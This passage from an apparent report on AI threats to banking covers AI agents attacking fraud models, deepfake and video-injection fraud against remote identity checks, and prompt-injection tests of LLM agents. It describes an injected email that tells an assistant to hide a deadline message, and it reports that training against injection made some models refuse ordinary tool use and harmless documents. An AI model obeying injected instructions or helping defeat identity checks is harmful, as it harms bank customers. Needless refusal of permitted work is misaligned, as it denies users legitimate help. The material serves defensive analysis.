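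- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model whose weights became public in November with a closed model from June. They did about equally well on three simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one.
- On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

None of these estimates measures attacks on machine-learning models, and AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities. But attacking a fraud model is mostly ordinary coding and data analysis, and given these figures, a lag of several years in those skills would be surprising. Criminals will probably be able to get a model as good as today's best closed ones, but without their safeguards, within about a year.

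They will also pay less for it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and after two years the decline slows to about fivefold a year. The estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of designing attacks.

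The simpler work was already cheap in early 2025. Carlini and colleagues spent between $0.51 and $3.74 attacking each defence, depending on the model, and needed only one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. Most fraud models are smaller than image classifiers and need even less computing power. Lower prices matter more for long projects such as the $282 TasteVal runs, and for an attacker who wants to run hundreds of them.

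### From image classifiers to banks

No published benchmark seems to test an AI agent against a realistic model of a bank's fraud or credit system, so this report has to rely on the evidence from images. That evidence understates the danger in some respects, because the 51 research defences were all built to withstand evasion, whereas many bank models have no such protection. A standard attack from a software library can succeed against an undefended model without help from AI. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that, in ordinary hacking, free toolkits already contain working exploits for common weaknesses and a language model adds little to them.

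But an agent attacking an image can change every pixel, while one attacking a payment faces the limits that FraudBench built into its tests. Many lenders also use decision trees, which rule out the second step in the table, although other methods don't need that step. An agent would have to find out which limits it faces and what type of model its target uses.

A bigger difference is that Carlini and colleagues gave their agents the source code, a working copy of the target and 1,000 examples. An outsider attacking a bank has none of these. The outsider's agent would have to build a surrogate using data and labels from elsewhere. Lending Club's public records could supply these for loans, but a bank's payment data are much harder to get.

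An AI model can also make up data. It has learned a good deal about how people spend money and could generate a million plausible payments in an afternoon. A surrogate trained on them would learn the AI model's version of normal spending, which could help with obvious cases such as a £900 purchase at three in the morning, but not a particular bank's threshold for flagging payments or which shops had a surge in fraud last week.

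One TasteVal experiment gives some idea of how much efficiency models lose when they can't test against the real target. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data that the models normally used to check their progress. In almost every run, the models built their own substitute tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Efficiency fell by about half for Opus 5.0 and slightly more for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but both were in the expected direction. An attacker with a surrogate is in a similar position, because success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the bank's system.

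Feedback from the real target can make up for a poor surrogate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, AI attackers tried to manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. They succeeded at most 1% of the time with their first message, but 8% to 19% of the time when they could read the replies and adapt over 15 rounds. The defenders had no memory, so a failed attempt did not make the next one harder. In practice, a bank may block a card well before the fifteenth attempt.

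Better prediction could reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score would stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. However, the models could see the scores of earlier experiments, while a card thief learns only whether an attempt was accepted or refused.

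In a rough calculation, AI makes stolen cards, rather than expertise, the main cost of an attack. Suppose that designing the attack costs as much as a TasteVal run, and that a thief also needs 300 stolen cards, at an invented price of $20 each, to learn what the bank accepts. The cards cost $6,000. The total is $15,123 with a human expert and $6,282 with Opus 5.5, or 58% less. If the price of AI then falls another 13-fold, the thief saves only $260 more, about 4%. When designing the attack costs this little, its profitability depends mainly on how many cards it needs, and a bank can raise that number by limiting attempts or delaying its response.

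AI could also help an attacker break into a bank or its supplier to get the missing data. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. But intruders who reach a bank's transaction records have other ways to make money, and many would not bother to train a fraud model on the records.

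AI helps people with legitimate access more than it helps outsiders. An engineer at a bank or a software supplier may have the model, labelled past transactions and a test system that answers unlimited queries, which is more than the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had. Until recently, many such employees would have lacked the skill to turn this into an attack. A trader whose messages the bank monitors would rarely have the same access, but could pay a colleague who does. FireEye rated evasion by insiders a low risk because of a lack of technology. That reason has weakened more for insiders with access to a model than for anyone outside the bank.

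## Recorded fraud against identity checks and the market for bypass services

An outsider attacking a bank's fraud model usually lacks the bank's data and learns little from each attempt. Remote identity checks are easier to attack because the applicant supplies the document, the selfie and the phone that sends them, and soon finds out whether the bank has opened the account. Courts in Shanghai and Amsterdam have convicted people who fooled such checks, and Hong Kong police have arrested several groups. FireEye did not rate identity checks in 2019, but crimes against them are more clearly documented than crimes against any other AI system in finance.

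### How the software decides

A remote identity check usually uses three programs. One examines the photographed passport or identity card for signs of forgery, another compares the photo on the document with the customer's selfie, and the third estimates whether the selfie shows a live person. Banks differ in how heavily they rely on each.

The comparison works by turning faces into numbers. A neural network converts each picture into a list of several hundred values, and its developers train it so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. Write *e(p)* for the list from the document photo and *e(s)* for the list from the selfie. The software reports a match if

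distance between *e(p)* and *e(s)* < *t*

where *t* is a threshold set by the bank or its supplier. If *t* is too low, the software rejects honest customers whose passport photos are ten years old. If it is too high, the software accepts strangers who look alike.

Suppose that *t* is 0.7 and a fraudster's face is at a distance of 1.2 from the victim's. The software would tell them apart, but a picture that blends the two faces might fall halfway between them, 0.6 from each, and match both. Real blends may not fall exactly halfway, but several of the criminals described below relied on this effect.

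A match shows only that two pictures resemble each other. The third program, liveness detection, checks whether one of them shows a person who is present during the check. Some versions require the applicant to blink or turn their head, and others use clues in the image itself.

When a fraudster holds a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera, the camera also records the flatness of the paper or the glare of the screen, and liveness software can learn to recognise these traces. In video injection, the fraudster bypasses the camera and replaces the live feed with a false one inside the device, as Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains, so there is no paper or screen to detect. The defender has to look for other evidence, such as signs that the video comes from a program that imitates a camera. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID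 Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes criminals who use software to imitate the phone that submits the recording.

### False invoices in Shanghai

The oldest well-documented case of video injection involved a tax platform. Starting in 2018, two people surnamed Wu and Zhou bought high-definition photos and personal information on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photos into videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. One suspect, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, said the phone's camera did not start during the check and the system received the prepared video instead. The platform then allowed the pair's shell company to issue tax invoices, which they supplied to clients.

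The false invoices totaled 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that a court jailed both defendants and fined them up to 70,000 yuan.

This is also one of the financial cases in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures that reproduces the entry, gives $77 million as the amount the pair collected. That seems to be the value of the invoices rather than the criminals' income, because a company that buys a false invoice to reduce its tax bill would pay only a fraction of the amount printed on it.

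### Bank accounts in Hong Kong and Amsterdam

In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had allegedly used at least 21 lost identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts. Thirty of the applications succeeded, according to the South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025). In half of those, the group had used AI to merge a member's face with the photo on the card, and in the rest it had replaced the photo with the member's own. The group then used the accounts to take out loans and make card purchases worth HK$860,000 (about US$110,000), and to launder more than HK$1.2 million.

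The plain swaps worked because the card and the selfie showed the same person and the banks had no other picture of the cardholder. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks have no way to verify every resident's face, so a fake card and a fake name that match each other may pass. The police did not say which method the group used in the 14 failed applications, so blending may still have worked better than swapping despite the even split.

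Police broke up another group in October 2025. It had opened 19 accounts with altered cards and used the cards to apply for about HK$220,000 in loans and credit, according to the Hong Kong government's *Measures to tackle identity theft of members of public*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2026. Officers arrested 23 people, including "stooges" whose accounts had handled more than HK$190 million in criminal proceeds.

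By the government's figures, the loan and credit card applications came to about 0.1% of the HK$190 million. A reader of the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*, published at the time of the arrests, could conclude that the loans and cards had produced the whole amount.

An earlier Hong Kong group seems to have had far less success with face-swapping. Between September 2022 and July 2023, it opened 54 bank accounts with stolen cards and submitted up to 90 loan applications. Lenders granted four loans, worth HK$200,000. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that members used a program to put other people's faces over their own during face checks, and that this worked once. CNN, citing police, reported in February 2024 that the group had used deepfakes at least 20 times to trick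 facial recognition. If those were attempts and only one worked, the success rate was 5% at most, compared with 68% for the group arrested in April 2025. But the later group altered the card instead of the face on camera, so the difference is not evidence that face-swapping software had improved.

In the Dutch case, a 34-year-old man used other people's genuine identity documents to open 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO. He found some of the documents on social media and obtained others by advertising a flat and asking prospective tenants for identification. He blended his own face with the photo on each document to produce a selfie that the software would accept.

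DutchNews.nl reported from the trial in *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) that the scheme came to light because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie that showed a man. The software had matched the two, and a human reviewer noticed the discrepancy, according to *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by Brightside, which sells security training. The defendant told the court that he knew nothing about deepfakes and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and made the images.

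In June 2026 the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (van Dijke, 2026) gives the same total sentence. Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation for the bank, or about €136 per account. This amount excludes most of the harm, because investigators linked the accounts to frauds in which callers posed as bank staff and persuaded people to move their money.

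Brightside adds that the man asked ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how somebody might get around the check. He made the images with separate face-swapping software, so the general-purpose AI model helped with his research but not with the attack.

American banks report a similar pattern. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, said that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023 and that criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently made by AI. They used the accounts to receive money from other crimes, including card fraud, loan fraud and online scams. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they rechecked the documents used to open the accounts. A reverse image search might show that the customer's face came from an online gallery of AI-made portraits. Banks can recheck the pictures only if they have kept them. ABN AMRO keeps its scan of a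 customer's document for up to seven years, according to its *About identification*.

FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks because a deepfake may behave inconsistently when it has to respond. It also warns that criminals try to avoid these checks by claiming technical problems or asking to use another channel.

An arrest in Spain in August 2026 supports that advice. A man had allegedly tried 38 times to pose as 30 people on live video to a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to prove their identity and sign documents online. His face-changing software failed briefly, and the camera recorded his real face. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) also reports that he used more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, so the deepfake was only one part of a large and laborious operation.

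### Faces stolen from customers

A criminal who opens an account in a stranger's name can take whatever the bank will lend. One who takes over an existing account can also take the balance, but the bank may already have a picture of the customer. In that case the criminal has to present the customer's own face, because a forged card with a swapped photo would not match the bank's picture.

In 2024 the security company Group-IB found GoldPickaxe, malware for iPhones and Android phones that prompts victims to scan their faces and submit photos of their identity documents. Thai banks use face recognition to approve logins and payments, so the scans could be valuable. Group-IB says the criminals use AI face-swapping services to turn the scans into deepfakes. But its report, *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, states that its researchers had not observed a documented case of anyone using the stolen data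 to access a bank account.

Other reports blur this distinction. Silicon.eu's *GoldFactory*, named after the group behind the malware, presents deepfake attacks on bank accounts as something the group already does. It mentions a Vietnamese victim who lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan in a similar app. A deepfake could explain that loss, but the malware also intercepts text messages, which a thief may have used to get into the account.

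The group is still active. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026), an advisory from the Bangladeshi government's computer-security team, warned banks in July of a resurgence. However, Group-IB describes the group's recent campaign in Indonesia as combining fake tax apps, phone calls and full control of the victim's phone. Criminals who control a phone that the bank already trusts may have little need to fake the customer's face.

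In an earlier Chinese case, a face check failed as the last barrier against an ordinary scam. In June 2021, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded a Beijing woman named Li to move her savings into a new account at the Bank of Communications. Scammers then took 430,000 yuan (about $60,000) within minutes, although face recognition was supposed to verify the transfer, according to Caixin Global's *The heated fight against facial recognition scams* (2022).

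### What criminals can buy

Criminals who can't write face-swapping software can buy it or hire someone to get past identity checks for them. Intel 471's *Follow the Money* (2026), based on monitoring of closed forums, marketplaces and chat groups from January 2025 to June 2026, describes what it calls a parallel underground industry for defeating selfie and liveness checks. Sellers offer AI-made selfies, face-swapped video, forged documents and ways to replace the camera feed. Some open accounts for their customers, and others promise to unfreeze cryptocurrency wallets.

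Cornerstone, a US homeland-security bulletin for the financial industry, reports that people with "limited technical knowledge" are using such services at scale. It also reports that a group based in Latin America has built a collection of identity documents and matching faces by buying them from their owners. A bank that examined one of those documents would find nothing wrong with it.

This trade resembles the rest of organised cybercrime. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* describes a criminal supply chain in which offenders provide services to one another. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI, deepfakes, and supply chain compromise* reports that ready-made fraud services made it easier for less skilled attackers to target financial institutions in 2025.

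An advertisement does not prove that a bypass service works. Sellers on criminal markets have reason to exaggerate, and Intel 471 has a commercial interest in reporting on them because it sells the monitoring that finds them. The court cases make the sellers' claims more credible, because people without any obvious expertise opened dozens of accounts with similar methods.

FireEye predicted in 2019 that ways of exploiting financial AI would become more common on underground forums, and this has happened for identity checks. Intel 471's summary mentions no comparable service for fooling credit or payment-fraud models. The likely reason is that a seller can offer the same face swap for use against hundreds of banks, since they all compare a face with a document, while an attack on a payment model would have to be adapted to each bank's customers and data.

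Criminals also lose almost nothing when an identity check rejects a selfie, whereas a card thief can lose a card with each refusal. Cornerstone describes criminals who submit slightly different versions of the same invented identity, changing the face or the background, until they learn what passes. They then use the successful versions at many other companies. The method works because each company treats an application as an isolated event.

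Some services supply real people instead of attacking a model. One seller that Intel 471 observed in May 2026 claimed to have people who would complete the verification in person for the buyer. The software then checks a real, live face and may be right to accept it, because the deception begins when that person hands over the account. In the Hong Kong case from October 2025, the HK$190 million passed through accounts held by such people. If banks get better at spotting deepfakes, criminals may pay more people to complete the checks with their own faces.

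### Why growth figures can mislead

Companies that sell identity checks regularly publish alarming growth rates. They see more attempts than anyone else, but they also earn more when banks are worried about fraud. CyberSec24 cites one such company, Entrust, which found that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. Cornerstone cites another, Sumsub, which reported a rise of more than 1,000% in deepfake incidents in North America.

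The figures would be hard to interpret even from a disinterested source, because a company can count only the fakes it recognises. An invented example shows how much difference this can make:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks performed | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Deepfakes among them (0.2%) | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Deepfakes detected | 800 | 2,100 |
| Deepfakes missed | 1,200 | 900 |

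The company's deepfake detections have risen by about 163% because it gained customers and its detector now catches 70% of deepfakes, up from 40%. The share of applicants using deepfakes has not changed, and fewer deepfakes have got through. A large percentage rise can also come from a small starting number. For example, going from three incidents to 33 is a 1,000% increase.

Cornerstone concludes from Sumsub's numbers that criminals are using AI to bypass face recognition. The criminal cases support that conclusion, but the growth rates don't, because the attempts a company detects have normally failed.

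### Whether a deepfake is adversarial machine learning

No public account of these crimes mentions anyone calculating how a bank's model would respond to a change in the image, which most white-box attacks do by computing gradients. The accounts are consistent with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, in which Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, choose them by cost and look for the weakest part of the whole system, of which the model is only one part. Their evidence included the phishing pages with cropped and blurred images.

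The identity cases fit this argument. At least 15 of the 30 successful applications in the first 2025 Hong Kong case needed only a replaced photo. Even specialists seem to succeed without computing gradients. In another MITRE ATLAS case study, testers at iProov, a company that sells face checks, got past liveness checks in a test environment with widely available face-swapping and virtual-camera software (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*).

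But recorded fraud shows only which methods attackers have needed, not everything they can do. If banks closed off the simple methods, calculated attacks would become more attractive, and criminals could buy them from the same kind of seller. Developers of face-swapping software already compute gradients when they train it, although not against a particular bank's model, and its users benefit without having to understand that work.

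People also disagree about whether a deepfake counts as adversarial machine learning. AVID files the Shanghai case under "Adversarial Example". On a stricter view, that term covers only inputs designed around the way a model processes them, and a convincing fake of a person's face is ordinary impersonation because it would fool people too. The recorded cases fall on different sides of that line, because different parts of the check failed:

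| Case | What the criminals falsified | What the software got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | The camera feed | It accepted a prepared video as a live person |
| Hong Kong, replaced photos | The identity card | It accepted a forged card, although the two faces did match |
| Amsterdam | The selfie | It matched the faces of two different people |

The Amsterdam case meets even the stricter definition reasonably well. The blended selfie exploited the way the software measures similarity, and a human reviewer saw at once that a man was not the woman on the card. The replaced photos in Hong Kong don't meet it, because a clerk comparing the card with the selfie would also have concluded that they showed the same person. The Shanghai case is harder to classify, because a clerk watching the video might or might not have found the movements odd.

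Evasion, broadly defined, means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. All three cases meet this definition if a trained model made the mistaken decision. The broader definition is better for testing FireEye's forecast, which was about operations against financial AI, not the mathematics behind them. For a bank choosing defences, the table is more useful than either definition, because better face matching would have helped ABN AMRO but not stopped the use of replaced photos in Hong Kong.

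Hong Kong plans to counter the forged cards by having phones read the chip in the identity card and checking the data against immigration records. The regulator intends to start testing this for remote account opening in 2026. The check should expose replaced and merged photos. A criminal with a lost card would then have to imitate the cardholder's face on camera, so video injection would remain a threat. The Hong Kong government is using AI to detect deepfakes at that stage. Registration for the system is voluntary, so banks cannot apply the check to everyone.

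### What the records miss

Fraud that gets past a bank's identity checks can go unrecognised because the bank sees only a new customer. If the customer borrows money and disappears, the loss looks like any other bad loan. If the account receives stolen money, the bank may record the case as money laundering. The real owner of a stolen identity may complain, but an invented identity has no owner to do so. Banks also have little reason to publish the cases they do recognise, since publicity could embarrass them and encourage others to try.

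Hong Kong's police keep no breakdown of the methods used in identity fraud, and neither the banking regulator nor the credit agencies count the cases that damage people's credit records. The published cases are also hard to add up, because a total might count some of the same accounts twice. The second Hong Kong group was active from September 2024 to April 2025, the month police arrested the first group. Both groups used lost identity cards and had members with links to triads, the local organised-crime gangs, but nobody has said publicly whether the two were connected.

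Public cases are probably not typical. A mismatched selfie exposed the Amsterdam scheme, and a software failure exposed the suspect in Spain. If each false account had a 2% chance of leading investigators to the whole scheme, someone who opened 46 accounts would have a 61% chance of being discovered, while someone who opened three would have a 6% chance. Public cases would then mostly involve people who opened many accounts or were careless, even if small operators were far more common.

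Press reports can distort the record in the other direction by combining attacks on identity checks with attacks on people. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, October 2026) reported a €95 million loss at the Italian bank Fideuram. The criminals used AI to impersonate someone and apparently deceived people, not a face check. The loss is nearly a thousand times the loans and card purchases in the first 2025 Hong Kong case, so including it in a total for "deepfake fraud against banks" would obscure the smaller losses.

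Counting attacks from MITRE ATLAS raises a different problem, because the catalogue lists both the Shanghai crime and the iProov test. In the United States, suspicious-activity reports could eventually provide a better count. FinCEN's 2024 alert asked banks to include a standard phrase in any report of suspected deepfake fraud, which makes the reports easy to find and compare from year to year. The reports would still include only the fakes that banks suspected.

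## Security tests of language-model assistants and agents

An assistant built on a language model accepts any text, whereas a remote identity check accepts a few fixed kinds of input, such as a photographed passport and a selfie. Much of the assistant's input may come from people the bank has never dealt with, and any of it could carry a prompt injection. The attacker therefore needs only a way to put text where the assistant will read it, not a surrogate model or the bank's data.

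### From an email to an unwanted action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly harmless example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a contract deadline and a marketing email from the attacker, and the assistant has to read both to decide which is urgent. In the marketing email, the attacker instructs the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

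The assistant needed permission to read the whole inbox, which let text in one message affect how it handled another. It also had permission to change messages, and used it to remove the unread mark that might have alerted the user. Without that second permission, it could still have written a misleading summary, but the deadline message would have stayed marked as unread.

At a bank, the same weakness could be trivial or very expensive. Suppose that an attacker's email reaches a loan officer's assistant, which obeys the hidden text:

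| What the bank allows the assistant to do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Summarise the email that the officer has open | The officer reads a false summary |
| Also search customer records | The officer sees another customer's details |
| Also send emails | The attacker receives those details |
| Also start payments | Money leaves a customer's account |

An assistant that can search records can do limited harm unless it can also send information out. A bank that approves each permission separately could overlook the combined risk, because both permissions are reasonable for an assistant that answers customers' questions.

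### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes what was then the largest public test of such attacks, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 language models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings with simulated tools, and participants tried to make them break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records or making an illegal purchase. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

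By those numbers, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 12.7% when measured against the number of user sessions, which was smaller. Indirect injections, hidden in material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%, respectively. A bank usually knows who is typing to its assistant but often not who wrote a document that a customer forwards.

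The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a publicly available model and then use it against a bank's assistant.

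Those models are now obsolete. Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up competition by the security company Gray Swan that tested only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). These rates can't be compared directly with the 27.1% from 2025, because they are per attempt instead of per session and because the new rules usually required the agent to hide what it had done from the user.

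Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message.

Even so, a low rate per attempt may not protect a bank from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

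1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 8.5%, an attacker needs eight attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, the attacker needs 139. These figures assume independent attempts, which real ones are not, and a few skilled participants seem to have produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so an ordinary criminal might need many more. But sending 139 emails costs almost nothing, while a card thief would have to buy 139 cards to make as many attempts.

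Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, it ran again as recently as August 2026, and its scenarios include unintended financial transactions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by that autumn, less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

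Kurakin's team, at Google DeepMind, suspected that the low scores were due more to the attacks being familiar than to the models being safe. They had groups of cooperating AI agents search for new injections in 100 simulated tasks. The agents reliably got past models that had looked robust, and more capable attacking models did better. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted poorly despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. A bank might choose such a model to save money or keep customer data on its own computers, but it would then depend more on protections outside the model.

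The experiment does not show that these attackers could empty an account, because the researchers chose harmless goals, such as making an agent record somebody's vital signs when its task was to book a tutoring session. A model that does this might still refuse to send money to a stranger. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the model, and the attacking agents could test their ideas repeatedly and see how close each one came to working. A bank's assistant would not normally give an outsider that much feedback.

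### Agents with financial tasks

Neither competition was designed around banking, but *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 31 simulated financial workplaces based on real regulatory cases, with tasks such as loan approval, insurance claims and the review of suspicious transactions. Each agent could read and change a database, so the researchers could check whether an attack had caused a forbidden action, such as a fraudulent approval, instead of judging only the agent's words.

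They defined 107 weaknesses, such as a way to bypass an authorisation check, and attacked each with eight techniques. The techniques ranged from disguised instructions to impersonating someone in authority. The table shows six of the ten models tested:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited by at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 71% |
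| GPT-5-Mini | 27% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 26% |

The last column is more informative for a bank because an attacker who fails with one technique can try another. The two Claude models were the most resistant, partly because they tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. All ten models are now at least a generation old, and their successors may do much better, as newer models have against Gray Swan's attacks.

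Yang and colleagues conclude that AI agents handling insurance are especially easy to manipulate, because claims involve discretion and urgent exceptions, while credit decisions follow clearer rules. This explanation is plausible, but the paper lists an insurance-claims reviewer, an investment adviser and a money-laundering analyst under "credit and lending". Its comparison of business lines is therefore weak evidence about which department would be the best target for a criminal.

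The attacks in *FinVault* arrive as requests from the agent's user, so they represent a dishonest customer or employee better than a stranger who hides text in a document. The benchmark counts every successful attack equally, whether it would cost the institution a few pounds or a few million. Its simulated systems are also smaller and simpler than a bank's.

*AI Security in Financial Services* (Brauchler, 2026) summarises what the security company NCC Group has seen at banks, insurers and asset managers. The company's testers regularly found AI systems with broader permissions than the systems needed. Some had credentials for internal applications and data stores, even though their owners believed the models were isolated in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to critical systems. A successful injection against such a system could change account information or start a payment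 process, and other systems would treat the action as normal business.

The testers also identified weaknesses in human review. They found instructions hidden in blank space and images, where a reviewer would not notice them. Some screens showed the reviewer one action while the model performed another. An employee who approves hundreds of requests a day may give customers little protection.

Connecting several agents creates a further problem. Brauchler describes a customer-facing assistant that passes information to an underwriting model, retrieves credit data and triggers the next steps of a loan decision. If the underwriting model accepts whatever the assistant sends without checking it, an applicant who manipulates the assistant can affect the loan without direct access to the more sensitive underwriting model.

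Brauchler gives no figures for how many institutions had these faults, and NCC Group sells the tests it recommends. But its findings concern the access that financial firms actually give their models, which the competitions had to simulate. They suggest that at least some firms have given assistants more access than their jobs required, which leaves an attacker more to gain.

### Defences and what they cost

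The simplest defence is to remove permissions. An assistant that cannot start payments cannot be tricked into starting one, however skilled the attacker or weak the model. A bank that wants an agent to pay bills has to let it make some payments, but the bank can limit the agent to existing payees and small amounts, or give it access to only one customer's records at a time.

When an agent does need a dangerous permission, the bank can put a check outside the model. For example, the payment system can refuse any new payee until the customer confirms the name, account number and amount in the bank's app. Hidden text may cause the model to request the payment, but it cannot change the payment system's rule. The confirmation screen must take its details from the payment system, because if the model writes them, the customer may approve what looks like a payment to an electrician while the money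 goes to someone else.

Confirmation also uses up the time the agent was meant to save. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 confirmations would take more than eight hours, and people who approve that many are likely to stop reading them. Asking only about unusual payments reduces the work but requires the bank to recognise those payments, perhaps with a fraud model that an attacker can also evade.

Another approach separates instructions from data. One component plans the task using only the user's request. A second reads the untrusted document and returns specific facts, such as an amount or a date, but has no tools. Text in the document then cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that Kurakin and colleagues cite, apply similar security principles.

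Separation does not protect against false information in a document. If a criminal sends an invoice with the wrong account number and the user asks the agent to pay it, the agent can follow its plan correctly and still pay the criminal. The design also makes an assistant less useful to employees who receive many client emails, because the assistant can never act on legitimate instructions in them.

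Banks can also add a guard model, which examines requests and blocks those that look like attacks. Yang and colleagues tested three on their financial scenarios:

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22% | 12% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests than of attacks. Even the best detector, Llama Guard 4, would be hard to use at a bank. If 10 out of 10,000 requests were attacks, it would catch about six and also flag nearly 3,000 legitimate requests. The false-alarm rates are approximate because the researchers used only 107 legitimate requests, but they are too high for routine customer service even allowing for any plausible error.

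Developers can instead train the model itself to ignore injected instructions. This may explain part of the improvement in the newest commercial models, but it can go badly wrong. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave small open-weight models 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. They compared the original models with versions trained by two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed:

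| Model | Original | Trained with StruQ | Trained with SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 80% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 14% | 1% |

Many failures began at the first step, before the agent had read any outside text. Models trained with SecAlign often refused to use their tools, while those trained with StruQ produced commands that the software could not interpret. The Llama model trained with StruQ got its first step wrong on 77% of tasks but usually recovered, whereas the Mistral models mostly kept retrying until they ran out of steps.

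The training also failed to make the models safer on a separate set of difficult attacks. The original Llama model refused 83% of them, compared with 37% after StruQ and 27% after SecAlign. Some of those attacks were harmful requests disguised as fiction, which the two methods were not designed to stop, so the lower refusal rates are weaker evidence against the methods than they appear. It is more worrying that the StruQ version of Llama rejected 71% of a small set of harmless technical documents that mentioned security, while the original rejected none.

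One of Li and Zhao's own results is evidence against their description of this loss of usefulness as a basic conflict between safety and capability. A version of SecAlign that Meta trained on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 completed 86% of the tasks and almost never refused harmless documents. However, its refusal rate on the difficult attacks was about 12 percentage points lower than that of Llama 3.1 without this training. Careful training can therefore avoid most of the damage to ordinary work, at least on small models, but a bank could not rely on it alone to stop an attack.

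### What supervisors were asking in autumn 2026

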